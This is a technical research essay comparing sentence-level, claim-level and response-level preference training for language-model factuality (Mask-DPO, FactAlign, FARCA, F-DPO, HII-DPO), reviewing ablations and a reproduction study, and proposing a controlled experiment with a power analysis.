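Mask-DPO raised the 8B model's score by nine points, almost to the level of the 70B model. The 8B model improved by making fewer claims, with correct ones falling by 28% and incorrect ones by 52%. The 70B model, with a similar score, made nearly twice as many correct claims. Readers would probably prefer the Mask-DPO biographies to the original ones if they want to avoid false statements, but perhaps not if they want to learn about the person.

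The shortening was selective, which counts in the method's favour. The model dropped 3.5 incorrect claims for every correct one, whereas cutting claims at random would have dropped only 1.9. So training did teach the model something about which claims to leave out.

However, the paper doesn't report biographies from the unmasked model, so we can't tell how much the mask contributed. FactTune used only response-level labels and came within 1.4 points of Mask-DPO, while keeping about 30% more correct claims. DPO also shortens answers without a mask. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) explains that more factual responses tend to be shorter because they leave out false statements, and that models trained with DPO learn this pattern and give much shorter answers. On the ANAH questions, the unmasked model shortened its answers even more than the masked one did.

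Gu and colleagues think the training changed the model's internal knowledge as well as its style. They base this partly on a test in which ANAH-v2 picked the most factual of up to 256 answers. With 256 answers, the original model's score rose to 81.0% and the trained model's to 94.1%, so extra sampling did not close the gap. But leaving out doubtful claims would have the same effect, because it raises the share of correct sentences in every sample. If the trained model had gained access to more facts, we would expect it to state more of them. By FActScore's count, it gave 5.9 correct claims per answer on the ANAH questions, almost the same as before training, and fewer than before on the biographies.

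### What the mask implies about implicit credit

The ablation is evidence against claim (c), that response-level labels produce a model as factual as finer labels would. Using the sentence labels in the loss improved the result on both graders, though the second improvement could be noise. Ordinary DPO most likely did not make full use of the data in this setup. It is too early to expect the same gain elsewhere, especially since *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) could not fully reproduce the published results of any factuality method it tested.

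Ordinary DPO on the same pairs achieved 19 of the 28 points that Mask-DPO gained on ANAH-v2, and four of the six points it gained on the reported FActScore. About two thirds of the improvement therefore needed no sentence labels in the loss, although the labels were still needed to choose the pairs.

Sentence labels don't guarantee good credit assignment either, because removing false sentences from the loss doesn't ensure that the model learns from the true ones for the right reason. In another experiment, Gu and colleagues gave the model the reference document when it wrote the chosen responses but not when it wrote the rejected ones. After training, only 39.4% of the model's sentences were correct, ten points below its score before training, even though one would expect the document to produce better pairs and the mask still removed the sentences labelled as errors. The model also wrote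 about three times as many sentences as the standard Mask-DPO model. Perhaps it learned to write detailed answers like those based on a document, without having the document.

The gain from masking doesn't settle claim (b), that token scores mark the errors. A model can give an error the lowest score in a response and still write it, so the unmasked model's token scores could be accurate even though masking helps. They could equally be poor, since the masked run doesn't use them.

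The SePO result in the appendix comes closest to testing whether implicit scores can replace factual labels. SePO uses a DPO-trained model to pick out the tokens worth training on, and it scored ten points below ordinary DPO. This seems to count against claim (b), but Gu and colleagues suggest that the result was poor because they used a ready-made scoring model that had not trained on their task. The table entry is also doubtful, since it lists 254 correct and 611.4 incorrect sentences, which would give 29%, not the reported 58.5%. A fairer test would take the scores from the unmasked DPO model that Gu and colleagues had already trained and compare them with ANAH-v2's labels for the same sentences.

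## Do other sentence-level and claim-level methods agree?

The Mask-DPO result comes from one team, and its size depends heavily on one grader. Two other teams removed finer-grained credit from their own methods, and both saw factuality fall slightly. But a reproduction of five factuality methods found almost no improvement from any of them, and another team reports a large improvement using only one true-or-false label per response.

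### A label for every sentence

Huang and Chen (2024), in *FACTALIGN*, built on KTO, DPO's unpaired relative, which gives each response its own label, good or bad. Let $R(y)$ be the log-ratio for a whole response, as $R(s)$ was for a sentence in the Mask-DPO loss. Leaving out adjustable weights, the loss for one response is

$$\ell(y) = \begin{cases} 1 - \sigma\big(\beta\,(R(y) - z)\big) & \text{if the response is good} \\ 1 - \sigma\big(\beta\,(z - R(y))\big) & \text{if the response is bad} \end{cases}$$

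Here $z$ measures how far the trained model has drifted from the reference model on average. It replaces DPO's other response as the point of comparison.

KTO extends easily to sentences because it doesn't need pairs. Huang and Chen treat the prompt and all earlier sentences as context, apply the KTO formula to each sentence, and average the results to get a loss they call fKTO. A sentence counts as good only if an automatic checker, which combines GPT-3.5 with Wikipedia search, finds support for every claim in it. The full FactAlign loss is the response-level loss plus twice the sentence-level loss.

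The two parts of the loss conflict when a good response contains a false sentence, because the response-level loss makes that sentence more likely and the sentence-level loss makes it less likely. Huang and Chen set β to 0.1 for responses and 0.5 for sentences. With those settings and equal weights for good and bad labels, the response-level push on each sentence starts at 0.025 and the sentence-level push starts at $0.25/n$, where $n$ is the number of sentences.

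In a response with ten sentences, the two pushes are equal, so the false sentence gets no net push, much as if Mask-DPO had masked it. A true sentence gets twice the usual push. In a response with 20 sentences, the sentence-level push is only half as strong, so training still makes the false sentence more likely.

Huang and Chen trained Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, for three rounds, sampling new responses before each round. Their main measure, F1@100, combines factual precision with recall, and an answer needs 100 supported claims for full recall. Training raised F1@100 from 61.7 to 86.5, but factual precision only from 77.4% to 79.6%. The average answer grew from 67 claims to 135. At those averages, supported claims rose from about 52 to 108 and unsupported ones from about 15 to 28. Mask-DPO's biographies, by contrast, became more precise by including less information.

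To measure what the sentence-level loss added, Huang and Chen trained for a single round with and without it.

| Training | F1@100 | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|
| Before alignment | 61.7 | 77.4% |
| Response-level and sentence-level losses | 77.1 | 78.4% |
| Response-level loss only | 73.1 | 73.3% |
| Without general preference data | 61.3 | 65.7% |

The sentence-level loss added 4.0 points of F1@100 and 5.2 points of precision. With response-level labels alone, precision fell below its starting point, probably because a response counted as good if its F1@100 was above 75, and a model can raise its F1@100 by writing more. A sentence counted as good only if it was true, so the ablation changes the criterion for the labels as well as how much text each label covers. In a separate experiment, Huang and Chen found that they could trade recall for precision by changing this criterion, so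 a response-level label based on precision might have prevented much of the fall.

The sentence-level loss also increases the total weight on factual training, and the ablation has no run that gives the response-level loss the same extra weight. Other settings matter about as much. When Huang and Chen kept both losses but required an F1@100 of 85 for a response to count as good, the model scored 73.7, almost the same as without the sentence-level loss.

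### Five methods, repeated by another team

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (October 2026) reproduced FactAlign and four other methods, but not Mask-DPO. It tested FactAlign in two ways and got opposite results.

The first test used Huang and Chen's released model, which is built on Llama-3-8B. On 190 prompts, its F1@100 was 2.68 points higher than the original Llama model's (confidence interval 1.28 to 4.15). Its answers had 6% more supported claims and 19% fewer unsupported ones. The improvement is real but smaller than the 7.3 points Huang and Chen reported for the same base model on their own version of the test.

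In the second test, the team retrained Gemma-2B for three rounds without the general preference data, and F1@100 fell by 2.64 points. Huang and Chen's own run without those data lost only 0.4 points. They noticed that models trained this way overfit and repeat themselves. The retrained model still had sentence-level labels, so those labels evidently aren't enough by themselves. But the team never turned off the sentence-level loss, so the reproduction can't show how much that loss contributes.

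The team also trained all five methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and compared them on the same benchmark. FLAME uses DPO on pairs ranked by factual precision. KnowRL, FAITH and FactGRPO (the team's name for the method from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*) use reinforcement learning with one reward per response. Only FactAlign's loss uses labels for units smaller than a response. The precision columns show the share of claims that a web search supports.

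| Method | TruthfulQA accuracy | Precision, biographies | Precision, general factual prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No factuality training | 41.6% | 35.1% | 61.8% |
| FLAME | 42.4% | 33.8% | 62.1% |
| FactAlign | 43.5% | 34.3% | 59.8% |
| KnowRL | 40.3% | 28.1% | 58.2% |
| FactGRPO | 23.1% | 34.2% | 62.4% |
| FAITH | 17.0% | 37.4% | 10.1% |

No method is significantly better than the untrained model on any measure in the table. FactAlign and FLAME, the two methods without reinforcement learning, are within about two points of the untrained model and of each other on the first two measures, and within 2.3 points on the third. On the general prompts, FactAlign has significantly lower recall than the untrained model.

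The study found two exceptions after removing claims irrelevant to the prompt. FAITH had significantly higher precision on biographies, but its answers were a few words long and averaged 0.4 supported claims. FactGRPO's F1 score on biographies was 1.7 points higher. That gain was significant when 20 supported claims counted as full recall, but not when 23 did.

These results are weaker evidence against the methods than they may seem. The team trained small adapters instead of whole models, often for fewer steps than the original papers, and trained each method only once. FactGRPO, for instance, got about a tenth of the training its paper used. The final stage of training, where most of these methods differ, barely changed the models. A method that needs longer training could look useless under these conditions.

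### Scores that depend on the checker

According to the same study, the scores depended more on the checker than on the method. Leaving out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on general prompts, for every method that wrote long answers. Checking biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of the web lowered precision by about 20 points. Using a different language model as judge changed up to a third of the verdicts on TruthfulQA.

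The choice of checker affected the differences between models as well as their scores, so comparisons can depend on the checker. FactAlign led the untrained model on TruthfulQA by 1.9 points with one judge and by 0.3 with the other. FactGRPO's biographies were slightly less precise than the untrained model's when checked against web evidence, but significantly more precise when checked against Wikipedia.

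Irrelevant claims matter because a model can learn to produce them. When the team asked a FactGRPO model for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer, it said it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named a few famous ones. Nearly all of this was true, so the answer scored 0.93 out of 1 for factuality. Sentence-level labels could encourage the same behaviour, because an irrelevant but true sentence counts as good. Mask-DPO's answers contain similar filler sentences.

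The checkers also make mistakes. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed with each other, the checker was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. A training method that relies on such a checker would make many true claims less likely.

A gain of a few points on one checker is therefore weak evidence by itself. This applies to FactAlign's ablation, because Huang and Chen used the same kind of checker to label the training sentences and to score the results.

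### Tracing claims to tokens

The closest test of claim-level credit, *FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), uses reinforcement learning instead of DPO. It trains models that write out their reasoning before answering. It starts from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each question and compares each response's reward with the group's average. Every token in a response gets the same score $A$, which is positive if the response did better than average. A false claim in a good response therefore gets the same upward push as the true ones, as it does in DPO.

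FARCA gives each claim its own score. GPT-4o first splits the reasoning into claims and copies the words that express each one. In "Marie Curie was a famous chemist, physicist, and writer", the claim that she was a writer is tied only to the word "writer". A program then matches those words to their tokens, which worked for about 98% of claims. Next, a smaller model compares the claim with passages from Wikipedia and gives it a score $r$ between −1 (contradicted) and +1 (supported).

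The last step estimates how far to trust that verdict. FARCA removes the evidence sentence most similar to the claim and runs the check again. If the score hardly changes, the verdict probably didn't depend on the evidence, so it gets a low weight $w$ between 0 and 1. The claim's tokens then get the score

$$\bar{A} = (1-w)\,A + w\,r\,|A|$$

Suppose a response has a score of 0.8 and contains a claim that the evidence contradicts, with $r = -0.9$. If $w$ is 0.7, the claim's tokens get a score of −0.26, so training makes them less likely even though it makes the rest of the response more likely. If $w$ is only 0.3, they get +0.34, so training still makes them more likely, but less strongly than the rest of the response.

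In a pilot study of 100 questions, Xie and colleagues found that shared credit had the wrong sign for a substantial portion of claims. In their training records, FARCA reversed the sign of the score for 10.7% of the passages that expressed claims. Under the formula, a reversal requires the checker's verdict to oppose the shared score and $w$ to be above one half, and only 36.3% of claims had a weight that high. So 10.7% is a rough lower bound on how often the checker disagreed with the shared sign, and the actual rate is probably higher. Among claims with enough weight for a reversal, roughly three in ten were reversed. The checker is automatic, so some of these disagreements will be its own errors.

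To test whether exact placement matters, Xie and colleagues averaged the claim scores within each sentence and gave that average to every token in the sentence. They kept the claims, the checking method, the weights and the reward for the whole response the same. The table shows average scores on four tests of factual accuracy for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba. The figure for plain GRPO is the mean of its four published scores.

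| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| GRPO without factual rewards | 23.2 |
| FARCA with credit spread over each sentence | 24.4 |
| FARCA with every verdict fully trusted | 24.4 |
| Full FARCA | 25.4 |

Spreading the credit over sentences lowered the average score by about one point, and the score fell on all four tests. Trusting every verdict lowered the average by the same amount. So in this experiment, knowing which labels to trust helped as much as knowing exactly where to apply them. The result is also less affected by the problem of using the labeller as the grader, because the model that checked claims during training didn't judge the test answers.

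But the effect is small. On TruthfulQA, the difference was 0.9 points, or about seven of the test's 817 questions, and the paper doesn't report how much results vary between training runs. The tests also use questions and short answers, so they don't measure how many claims in a long biography are true.

The comparison with plain GRPO is harder to interpret. FARCA scored 63.2% on competition mathematics and plain GRPO scored 53.2%, although both trained on the mathematical problems in the standard way, without factual credit. Better credit for factual claims may have improved reasoning in general, but the two runs may also have differed in other ways. The ablation is safer evidence because it compares two versions of FARCA.

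### One true-or-false label per response

*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) reports the most impressive result for response-level labels. Its method, F-DPO, gives each response one label, factual or hallucinated, and makes two changes to DPO.

F-DPO's first change corrects the preference pairs, because people and automatic judges sometimes prefer a confident false answer to a plain true one. It swaps the two responses when the chosen one is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, and leaves the pair unchanged when both have the same factuality label.

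The second change makes DPO train harder on pairs in which only the rejected response is hallucinated. Let $m$ be the difference between the two implicit rewards, as before, and let $\Delta h$ be 1 for these pairs and 0 for all others. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{F-DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(m - \beta\lambda\,\Delta h\right)$$

Chaduvula and colleagues set λ to 100. If β is 0.1, this subtracts 10 from the difference, so when $m$ is 3, F-DPO pushes about 20 times as hard as ordinary DPO. It still pushes equally on every token in the response, so it adds no information about where the error is.

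The team measured the hallucination rate, the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality. The results below are for three of the seven models they trained.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.424 | 0.072 | 0.072 |
| DPO | 0.302 | 0.080 | 0.092 |
| DPO with swapped pairs | 0.280 | 0.036 | 0.064 |
| DPO with the extra margin | 0.150 | 0.032 | 0.088 |
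| F-DPO (both changes) | 0.084 | 0.008 | 0.068 |

For Qwen3-8B, the hallucination rate fell from 0.424 to 0.084, and most of the improvement over DPO came from the extra margin. Training harder on the right pairs can therefore greatly reduce hallucination without sentence-level labels. This adds to the doubt about how much of Mask-DPO's gain comes from better credit assignment.

The data may contain more information about where the errors are than the labels alone. To get enough hallucinated responses, Chaduvula and colleagues asked a language model to rewrite correct answers to include two or three factual errors. If they paired each rewrite with its original, the two could be close to a minimal-edit pair, which helps show which words were wrong.

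The hallucination rate may also reflect harmful content as well as factual errors. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks for a guide to breaking a government agency's encryption. The DPO model complied and got a factuality score of 1 out of 10, on the grounds that its answer promoted illegal actions. The F-DPO model refused and got 9. A model could therefore lower its measured hallucination rate by refusing harmful requests, without learning any more facts. GPT-4o-mini also labelled the training data, although its scores agreed well with human ones on a sample of answers.

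F-DPO's results on other tests are mixed. Qwen3-8B improved the most on the team's own test, but its hallucination rate on AlpacaEval prompts rose slightly, from 0.017 before training to 0.030 after F-DPO. On TruthfulQA, F-DPO raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy in choosing the one true answer from 50.0% to 58.5%, while ordinary DPO lowered it to 47.2%.

F-DPO shows that response-level labels can greatly improve a model's measured factuality when they reflect truth instead of general preference. Chaduvula and colleagues didn't compare F-DPO with a sentence-level or claim-level method, so finer labels might still help. Ordinary DPO may have been a weak baseline, since it trained on pairs in which the false response was sometimes marked as preferred.

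### Sentence pairs for image descriptions

Image description is a simpler setting, because a program can check whether an object is in the picture. In *HII-DPO*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied a common error in which a model mentions an absent object because it fits the scene. They masked objects in photographs, such as the sink in a kitchen, and asked the model for ten descriptions of each altered image. They kept the images for which at least five descriptions mentioned the missing object.

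They then built preference pairs in which the two responses have the same opening and differ only in the next sentence. An object detector confirms that the chosen sentence mentions only objects in the image, while the rejected sentence mentions at least one that isn't there. The loss is ordinary DPO, but all of the training signal comes from the sentences that differ.

On a standard test, the method cut the share of descriptions that mention a non-existent object from 46.0% to 2.9% for LLaVA-1.5-13B, an open image model. A model trained with ordinary DPO scored 6.7%, but it came from another project and hadn't trained on Yang and colleagues' altered images, so the difference could come from the data instead of the shorter responses.

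The paper's ablations suggest that the data matter a great deal. With the smaller LLaVA-1.5-7B, the full method reached 4.0%. When Yang and colleagues masked each object only once, instead of repeatedly until the detector no longer found it, the share was 9.2%. Both versions used sentence pairs, yet they differ by more than HII-DPO and ordinary DPO do on the 13B model. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*, an earlier paper that also uses sentence pairs with a shared opening, reached 5.5% on the 7B model. Sentence pairs clearly work for this task, but these comparisons don't show how much worse full responses would do with the same images.

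### Which comparisons change only the granularity?

A test of whether finer labels help should compare two training runs that use the same data and the same judgments about what is true, and differ only in how much text each judgment covers. The table shows how close each comparison comes to meeting these conditions.

| Comparison | Same data and judgments? | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Mask-DPO with and without the mask | Yes | Strength and balance of training |
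| FactAlign with and without the sentence-level loss | Yes | What the labels reward, and the total weight on factual training |
| FARCA with claim-level and sentence-level credit | Yes, though each model writes its own responses during training | Number of tokens that receive factual credit |
| F-DPO and ordinary DPO | Same source data, but F-DPO adds factual labels | Order and weight of pairs; both use whole responses |
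| HII-DPO and ordinary DPO | No | Images, responses and judgments |
| Methods in the 2026 reproduction | No | Almost everything except the base model and the tests |

FARCA's ablation is the cleanest because it keeps the same rules for judging claims and changes only which tokens receive the result. But it compares claim-level credit with sentence-level credit. It has no version that keeps the factual reward for the whole response and gives every token the same score, which is needed to test claim (c).

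Mask-DPO and FactAlign compare sentence-level training with response-level training. In both, the response-level run already benefits from judgments about parts of a response, because Mask-DPO uses them to choose the preference pairs and FactAlign uses them to label the responses. Using these judgments directly in the loss still helped, though other changes could explain some of the gain.

Finer labels did better in all three ablations, which makes it more likely that response-level training leaves some factual information unused. F-DPO's success is compatible with this, since a response-level method can beat ordinary DPO and still do worse than a method that applies the same judgments to each sentence.

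## What experiment would settle the question?

A decisive experiment would train copies of one model on the same preference pairs and vary only which parts of each response the loss uses. Nobody appears to have published this experiment in full. The design proposed below extends the masked and unmasked runs by Gu and colleagues with controls that other teams have tried separately, mostly for other purposes.

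### Seven ways to train on the same prompts

Every run would use the same prompts, base model, factual labeller and number of training steps. All but the last would also use the same pairs:

- **Plain DPO** uses every token of both responses.
- **Truth mask** drops the false sentences of the chosen response and the true sentences of the rejected one, as Mask-DPO does.
- **Random mask** drops the same number of tokens from each response, in whole sentences picked at random.
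- **Rescaled β** is plain DPO with β adjusted to match the strength of training under the truth mask.
- **Self-derived mask** drops as much text as the truth mask, but picks the sentences by the token log-ratios of a first DPO run.
- **Claim mask** drops single claims instead of whole sentences.
- **Minimal edits** is plain DPO on pairs whose responses differ only in the errors.

Holding the pairs constant is important because they can affect the result more than the mask does. When Gu and colleagues sampled their training responses at different temperatures (which set how randomly a model picks its words), the masked model's share of correct sentences varied by 12.2 points, from 65.3% to 77.5%, while the mask added only 9.1 points.

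Plain DPO and the truth mask have already been run, but the random mask has only a partial precedent. Saini and colleagues trained with a random mask but didn't match the amount of text it removed. They did match it in a separate test, where they deleted tokens from finished responses and had a fixed reward model choose the better response. The model agreed with human labels 61.4% of the time when they deleted the most frequent tokens and 56.7% when they deleted the same number of random tokens. A training run also needs to match the amount of text removed.

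The random mask should also copy the truth mask's balance between the two responses. Take the earlier pair with eight true and two false sentences in the chosen response, and six true and four false in the rejected one. The truth mask drops two sentences from the chosen response and six from the rejected one, so the random mask must do the same. On average, it leaves these pushes:

| | Plain DPO | Random mask | Truth mask |
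|---|---|---|---|
| Net push on true sentences | +2 | +4 | +8 |
| Net push on false sentences | −2 | 0 | −4 |
| Pushes in the wrong direction | 8 of 20 | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

A random mask therefore strengthens the push toward true sentences and removes the push against false ones, without any information about which sentences are true. If it improves factuality, part of Mask-DPO's gain may come from changing the balance between these two pushes.

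The random mask should drop whole sentences, because the kind of token masked affects training even when the tokens aren't labelled. In ordinary language-model training, *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) found that masking tokens the model already predicts confidently worked better than masking tokens at random. The random mask should also stay fixed throughout training, like the truth mask, because redrawing it every epoch would be a different and possibly stronger form of regularization.

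### Matching the strength of training

As before, let $k$ and $h$ be the parts of the margin from the kept and dropped sentences. To rescale β, one would record the average of $\sigma(-k)$ under the truth mask in a short pilot run, then pick the β at which the average of $\sigma(-k-h)$ under plain DPO is the same. Changing β also multiplies the whole gradient by a constant, but this should matter little with AdamW, which Gu and colleagues used, because AdamW divides each update by the recent size of the gradient.

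This matches the strength only on average. A more exact control would keep plain DPO's multiplier for every pair and mask only the gradient:

| Version | Update is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Plain DPO | $\sigma(-k-h)\,\nabla(k+h)$ |
| Truth mask | $\sigma(-k)\,\nabla k$ |
| Truth mask with plain DPO's multiplier | $\sigma(-k-h)\,\nabla k$ |

If the last version keeps the full gain, the change in the multiplier was not responsible for it.

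### Letting DPO choose its own mask

The self-derived mask tests whether response-level labels already contain the information that the truth mask gets from sentence labels. The most similar existing method is SePO, from *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*. SePO trains a scoring model with DPO, then keeps the 30% of tokens with the highest log-ratios in each chosen response and the 30% with the lowest in each rejected one. But its final loss also drops the reference model and averages over length, so a comparison with DPO changes several things at once. The proposed experiment would keep the DPO loss and average the log-ratios within each sentence. It would then drop the lowest-scoring sentences from the chosen response and the highest-scoring ones from the rejected response, until it had removed as much text as the truth mask does.

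A model shouldn't score the pairs it trained on. Plain DPO may have raised the probability of a false sentence because it was in a chosen response, and the mask would then keep that sentence. One can avoid this by splitting the topics in half, training a DPO model on each half, and using each model to score the half it didn't train on. Both models should finish training before they score anything, since Zhao and colleagues found that the ranking of tokens changes a good deal during training.

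A useful check would be to reverse the mask, dropping the sentences that the self-derived mask would keep. If the reversed mask worked as well as the original, the log-ratios could not be the reason for the gain. *Beyond Uniform Credit* (2026) tried a similar check in reinforcement learning on maths problems, and reversing its token weights consistently reduced performance.

A failure would be harder to interpret, because the choice of reference model can affect the scores. *Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training* (2025) also selects tokens by log-ratio, and reports that a stronger reference model makes the scores more accurate. But a stronger model adds its own knowledge, so success with one would not show that the response-level labels were enough.

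### Claims and minimal edits

To compare claim masks with sentence masks, the labeller should judge each claim once, and a sentence should count as false if any of its claims is false. Both masks then use the same verdicts. The closest precedent outside the claim-level credit work described earlier is *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning and applies its factual reward only to the tokens that state claims. But it adds up the verdicts on all the claims in an answer, so it doesn't reward true claims separately from false ones.

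For the minimal-edit pairs, an editor would correct every false claim in each rejected response, and the corrected version would be the chosen response. This is the least controlled of the seven runs because it changes the text. Gu and colleagues' masked model reached only 59.4% when a different model, InternLM2, wrote the training responses, so corrections that the base model would not have written could hurt training for reasons unrelated to credit assignment.

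Masking the words that both responses share in an ordinary pair does not reproduce the exact cancellation in a minimal-edit pair, because the shared words usually have different contexts. *TD-DPO* (2026), which trains models not to flatter users in dialogues about autism care, tried this masking as an ablation. Its main score fell from 92.31 to 87.91, and the outputs became longer and more repetitive.

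### What each hypothesis predicts

The experiment should distinguish between three explanations. DPO's implicit credit assignment may be sufficient, factual labels may add information that DPO can't recover, or masks may help only by regularizing training.

| Comparison | Implicit credit suffices | Labels add information | Masks only regularize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth mask vs plain DPO, as pairs are added | Gap shrinks toward zero | Gap persists | Gap probably shrinks |
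| Same comparison, for facts seen once | Gap shrinks here too | Largest gap | No special gap |
| Random mask vs plain DPO | Little or no gain | Little or no gain | Most of the truth mask's gain |
| Rescaled β vs plain DPO | Little or no gain | Little or no gain | A gain, if training strength is the cause |
| Self-derived vs truth mask | Equal | Clearly worse | Equal, and no better than random |
| Claim vs truth mask | Equal | Better | Equal, if both remove similar amounts |
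| Minimal edits vs plain DPO | Ahead with few pairs, level with many | Ahead throughout | No clear prediction |

A shrinking gap isn't enough to support implicit credit, because regularization also tends to matter less as data increase. The random mask is needed to distinguish these two explanations.

Each explanation could also be partly right. Suppose the truth mask gains nine points over plain DPO, the self-derived mask seven, and the random mask three. Then roughly three points would come from regularization and six from knowing which sentences are true. The self-derived mask would have recovered four of those six points without sentence labels. Plain DPO would still have failed to use that information, so claim (b) would have some support, while claim (c) would be false for ordinary training.

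Gu and colleagues have already run half of the scaling experiment. Their masked model scored 65.0% with a third of the topics, 71.6% with two thirds and 77.5% with all of them. They didn't report unmasked models trained on the smaller sets, so nobody knows whether the gap between masked and unmasked models was growing or shrinking as topics were added. The masked score still rose by about six points with the last third of the topics, which suggests that the new experiment should also include a larger set than theirs.

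At each dataset size, the masked and plain runs should take the same number of steps. Across sizes, fixing the number of passes through the data is better. Gu and colleagues' 8,046 questions give at most about 377 steps over three passes. Taking 377 steps on a third of the data would require nine passes, and overfitting could then widen the gap.

Their test topics never appear in training, so they can't show what a model learned about a fact it saw once. A second test set should contain new questions about the training topics, with false claims grouped by how many training pairs contained them and whether they appeared in the chosen or rejected response. The most informative claims are those that appeared once, in a chosen response. Plain DPO directly pushes up the probability of such a claim, while the truth mask leaves it out of the loss. If the model trained with plain DPO repeats these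 claims no more often than the masked model does, its generalization from other pairs has offset the push toward the false claim.

### A separate test of localization

Training results can't show whether the log-ratios identify errors, so claim (b) needs its own test. Before DPO training, the model would answer two sets of questions, one about facts in the training pairs and one about facts not in them. In each false claim, annotators would mark the shortest span that makes it false. The trained plain DPO model would then score every token in these answers by its log-ratio.

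One baseline would score the same tokens by the reference model's own probability for each, which requires no preference training. If log-ratios do no better, they may only be marking unlikely words. The test should also compare true and false claims to which the reference model assigned about equal probability.

The other baseline is an explicit detector, like those Min, Pang and colleagues trained on token labels. They used mainly mathematical data, so this detector would need factual training data. Their labelling procedure is useful here because it addresses a common problem. Language models often paraphrase an error when asked to quote it, so the procedure includes a step that matches each quotation to the exact words of the answer. This step succeeded about 98% of the time.

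They also score error-free answers separately, because a detector can find more errors just by flagging more tokens overall. The training that made their smallest detector much better at finding errors also raised the share of tokens it wrongly flagged in error-free MATH answers from about 1% to 5%. Perfect agreement with the labels isn't a realistic target for any method, since even GPT-5's own annotations scored only 86.7 against labels that combined them with o3's.

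For facts seen in training, the experiment should compute the AUROC (the chance that a false token looks more suspicious than a true one) within each response, then average the results. DPO may lower the log-ratios of a whole rejected response, including its true sentences. Rejected responses contain more errors, so if tokens from all responses were pooled, the scores would appear to detect false tokens even if they only reflected which response had lost. Results for the first token of each false span should be reported separately, because later tokens often follow from it almost automatically.

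The unseen facts should include topics both close to and far from the training topics. Gu and colleagues' masked model scored 73.4% when trained on the half of their topics closest to the test topics, as measured by the model's internal representations, and 68.9% when trained on the more distant half. Log-ratios may similarly work on a cosmonaut's biography after training on other cosmonauts' biographies, but fail on a poet's.

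If implicit credit works, the log-ratios should identify errors on unseen facts better than the reference model's probabilities do, and nearly as well as the detector. Success only on seen facts would suggest that the model has memorised particular claims but has not learned to recognise errors.

### Measuring factuality

The grader should use a different model and a different evidence source from the labeller, since scores can depend on both. People should also check a sample of its verdicts. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* had two annotators audit 300 claims, and both judged that 24 of them were not claims at all.

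Automatic scores also vary from one grading session to the next. In that study, two scoring runs on the same responses extracted identical lists of claims from fewer than half of them. The grader should therefore score all answers in one session, in random order and without any indication of which model wrote them.

Precision is only comparable between answers of similar length. Each prompt could request 15 facts, and the grader would score the first 15 relevant claims. If an answer contains fewer, one version of the score should count the missing claims as unsupported, and the other should leave them out. If a method wins in both versions, its advantage doesn't come from making fewer claims.

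This choice can change which of Gu and colleagues' models scores higher on biographies. *Think Through Uncertainty* rewards each correct claim and subtracts a fixed penalty for every claim. If the penalty is 0.3 of the reward for a correct claim, the masked model's biographies score 3.9 and the original model's score 2.3. If it is 0.2, the masked model's score 6.7 and the original model's score 7.2. Below a penalty of about 0.22, the original model scores higher even though the masked model's precision is nine points higher.

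Each version of training needs several runs with different random seeds. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) is a precedent from ordinary fine-tuning. It trained three models with a loss mask and three without, using the same data, settings and seeds. Masking helped in all nine comparisons, by 0.8 to 4.2 points.

Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole questions, because claims in the same answer tend to be right or wrong together. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* did this 10,000 times for each comparison, keeping the two models' answers to a question together. Its intervals don't include variation between training runs, because it trained each method only once. The new experiment should resample the runs as well.

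### How many questions and training runs?

Suppose the aim is to detect a gap of three points in precision between two versions of training. The estimate below assumes:

- an 80% chance of detecting a true three-point gap, with a two-sided test at the 5% level;
- the same questions for both versions, with independent results from question to question;
- a standard deviation of σ points, across questions, in the difference between the two versions' scores;
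- a standard deviation of τ = 1 point between training runs of the same version, with independent runs;
- approximately normal averages, and one comparison chosen in advance.

With $n$ questions and $R$ runs of each version, the variance of the measured gap is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \frac{2\tau^2}{R}$$

This is slightly pessimistic, because averaging several runs also reduces some of the noise in each question's score. For 80% power, the variance must be no more than $(3/2.80)^2 = 1.15$, where 2.80 is the sum of the normal cut-offs for the significance level (1.96) and the power (0.84).

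Published intervals give a rough idea of σ. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reported an interval of 1.28 to 4.15 points for the released FactAlign model on 190 prompts, which implies a σ of about 10, although that was for F1@100, not precision. When the team scored one model twice on 64 prompts, the interval was −2.05 to 5.04, which implies a σ of about 14 from repeated scoring alone. A σ of 15 therefore seems a reasonable middle value.

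There is much less evidence about τ. Gu and colleagues' models trained on two random halves of the data differed by only half a point, but two runs provide very little information about the spread. The table shows how many questions the experiment would need.

| Runs of each version | σ = 10 | σ = 15 | σ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not possible | Not possible | Not possible |
| 2 | 682 | 1,535 | 2,728 |
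| 3 | 209 | 469 | 834 |
| 5 | 134 | 302 | 536 |

With only one run of each version, no number of questions is enough, because differences between runs alone contribute a variance of 2. Five runs and about 300 questions would be enough in the middle case. The normal approximation is somewhat optimistic for so few runs, so six runs and 400 questions would be safer. Gu and colleagues' test set has 177 questions.

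Testing several comparisons requires more questions. With five comparisons, Holm's correction requires the smallest p-value to be below 1% instead of 5%, which raises the middle case from about 300 questions to 610.

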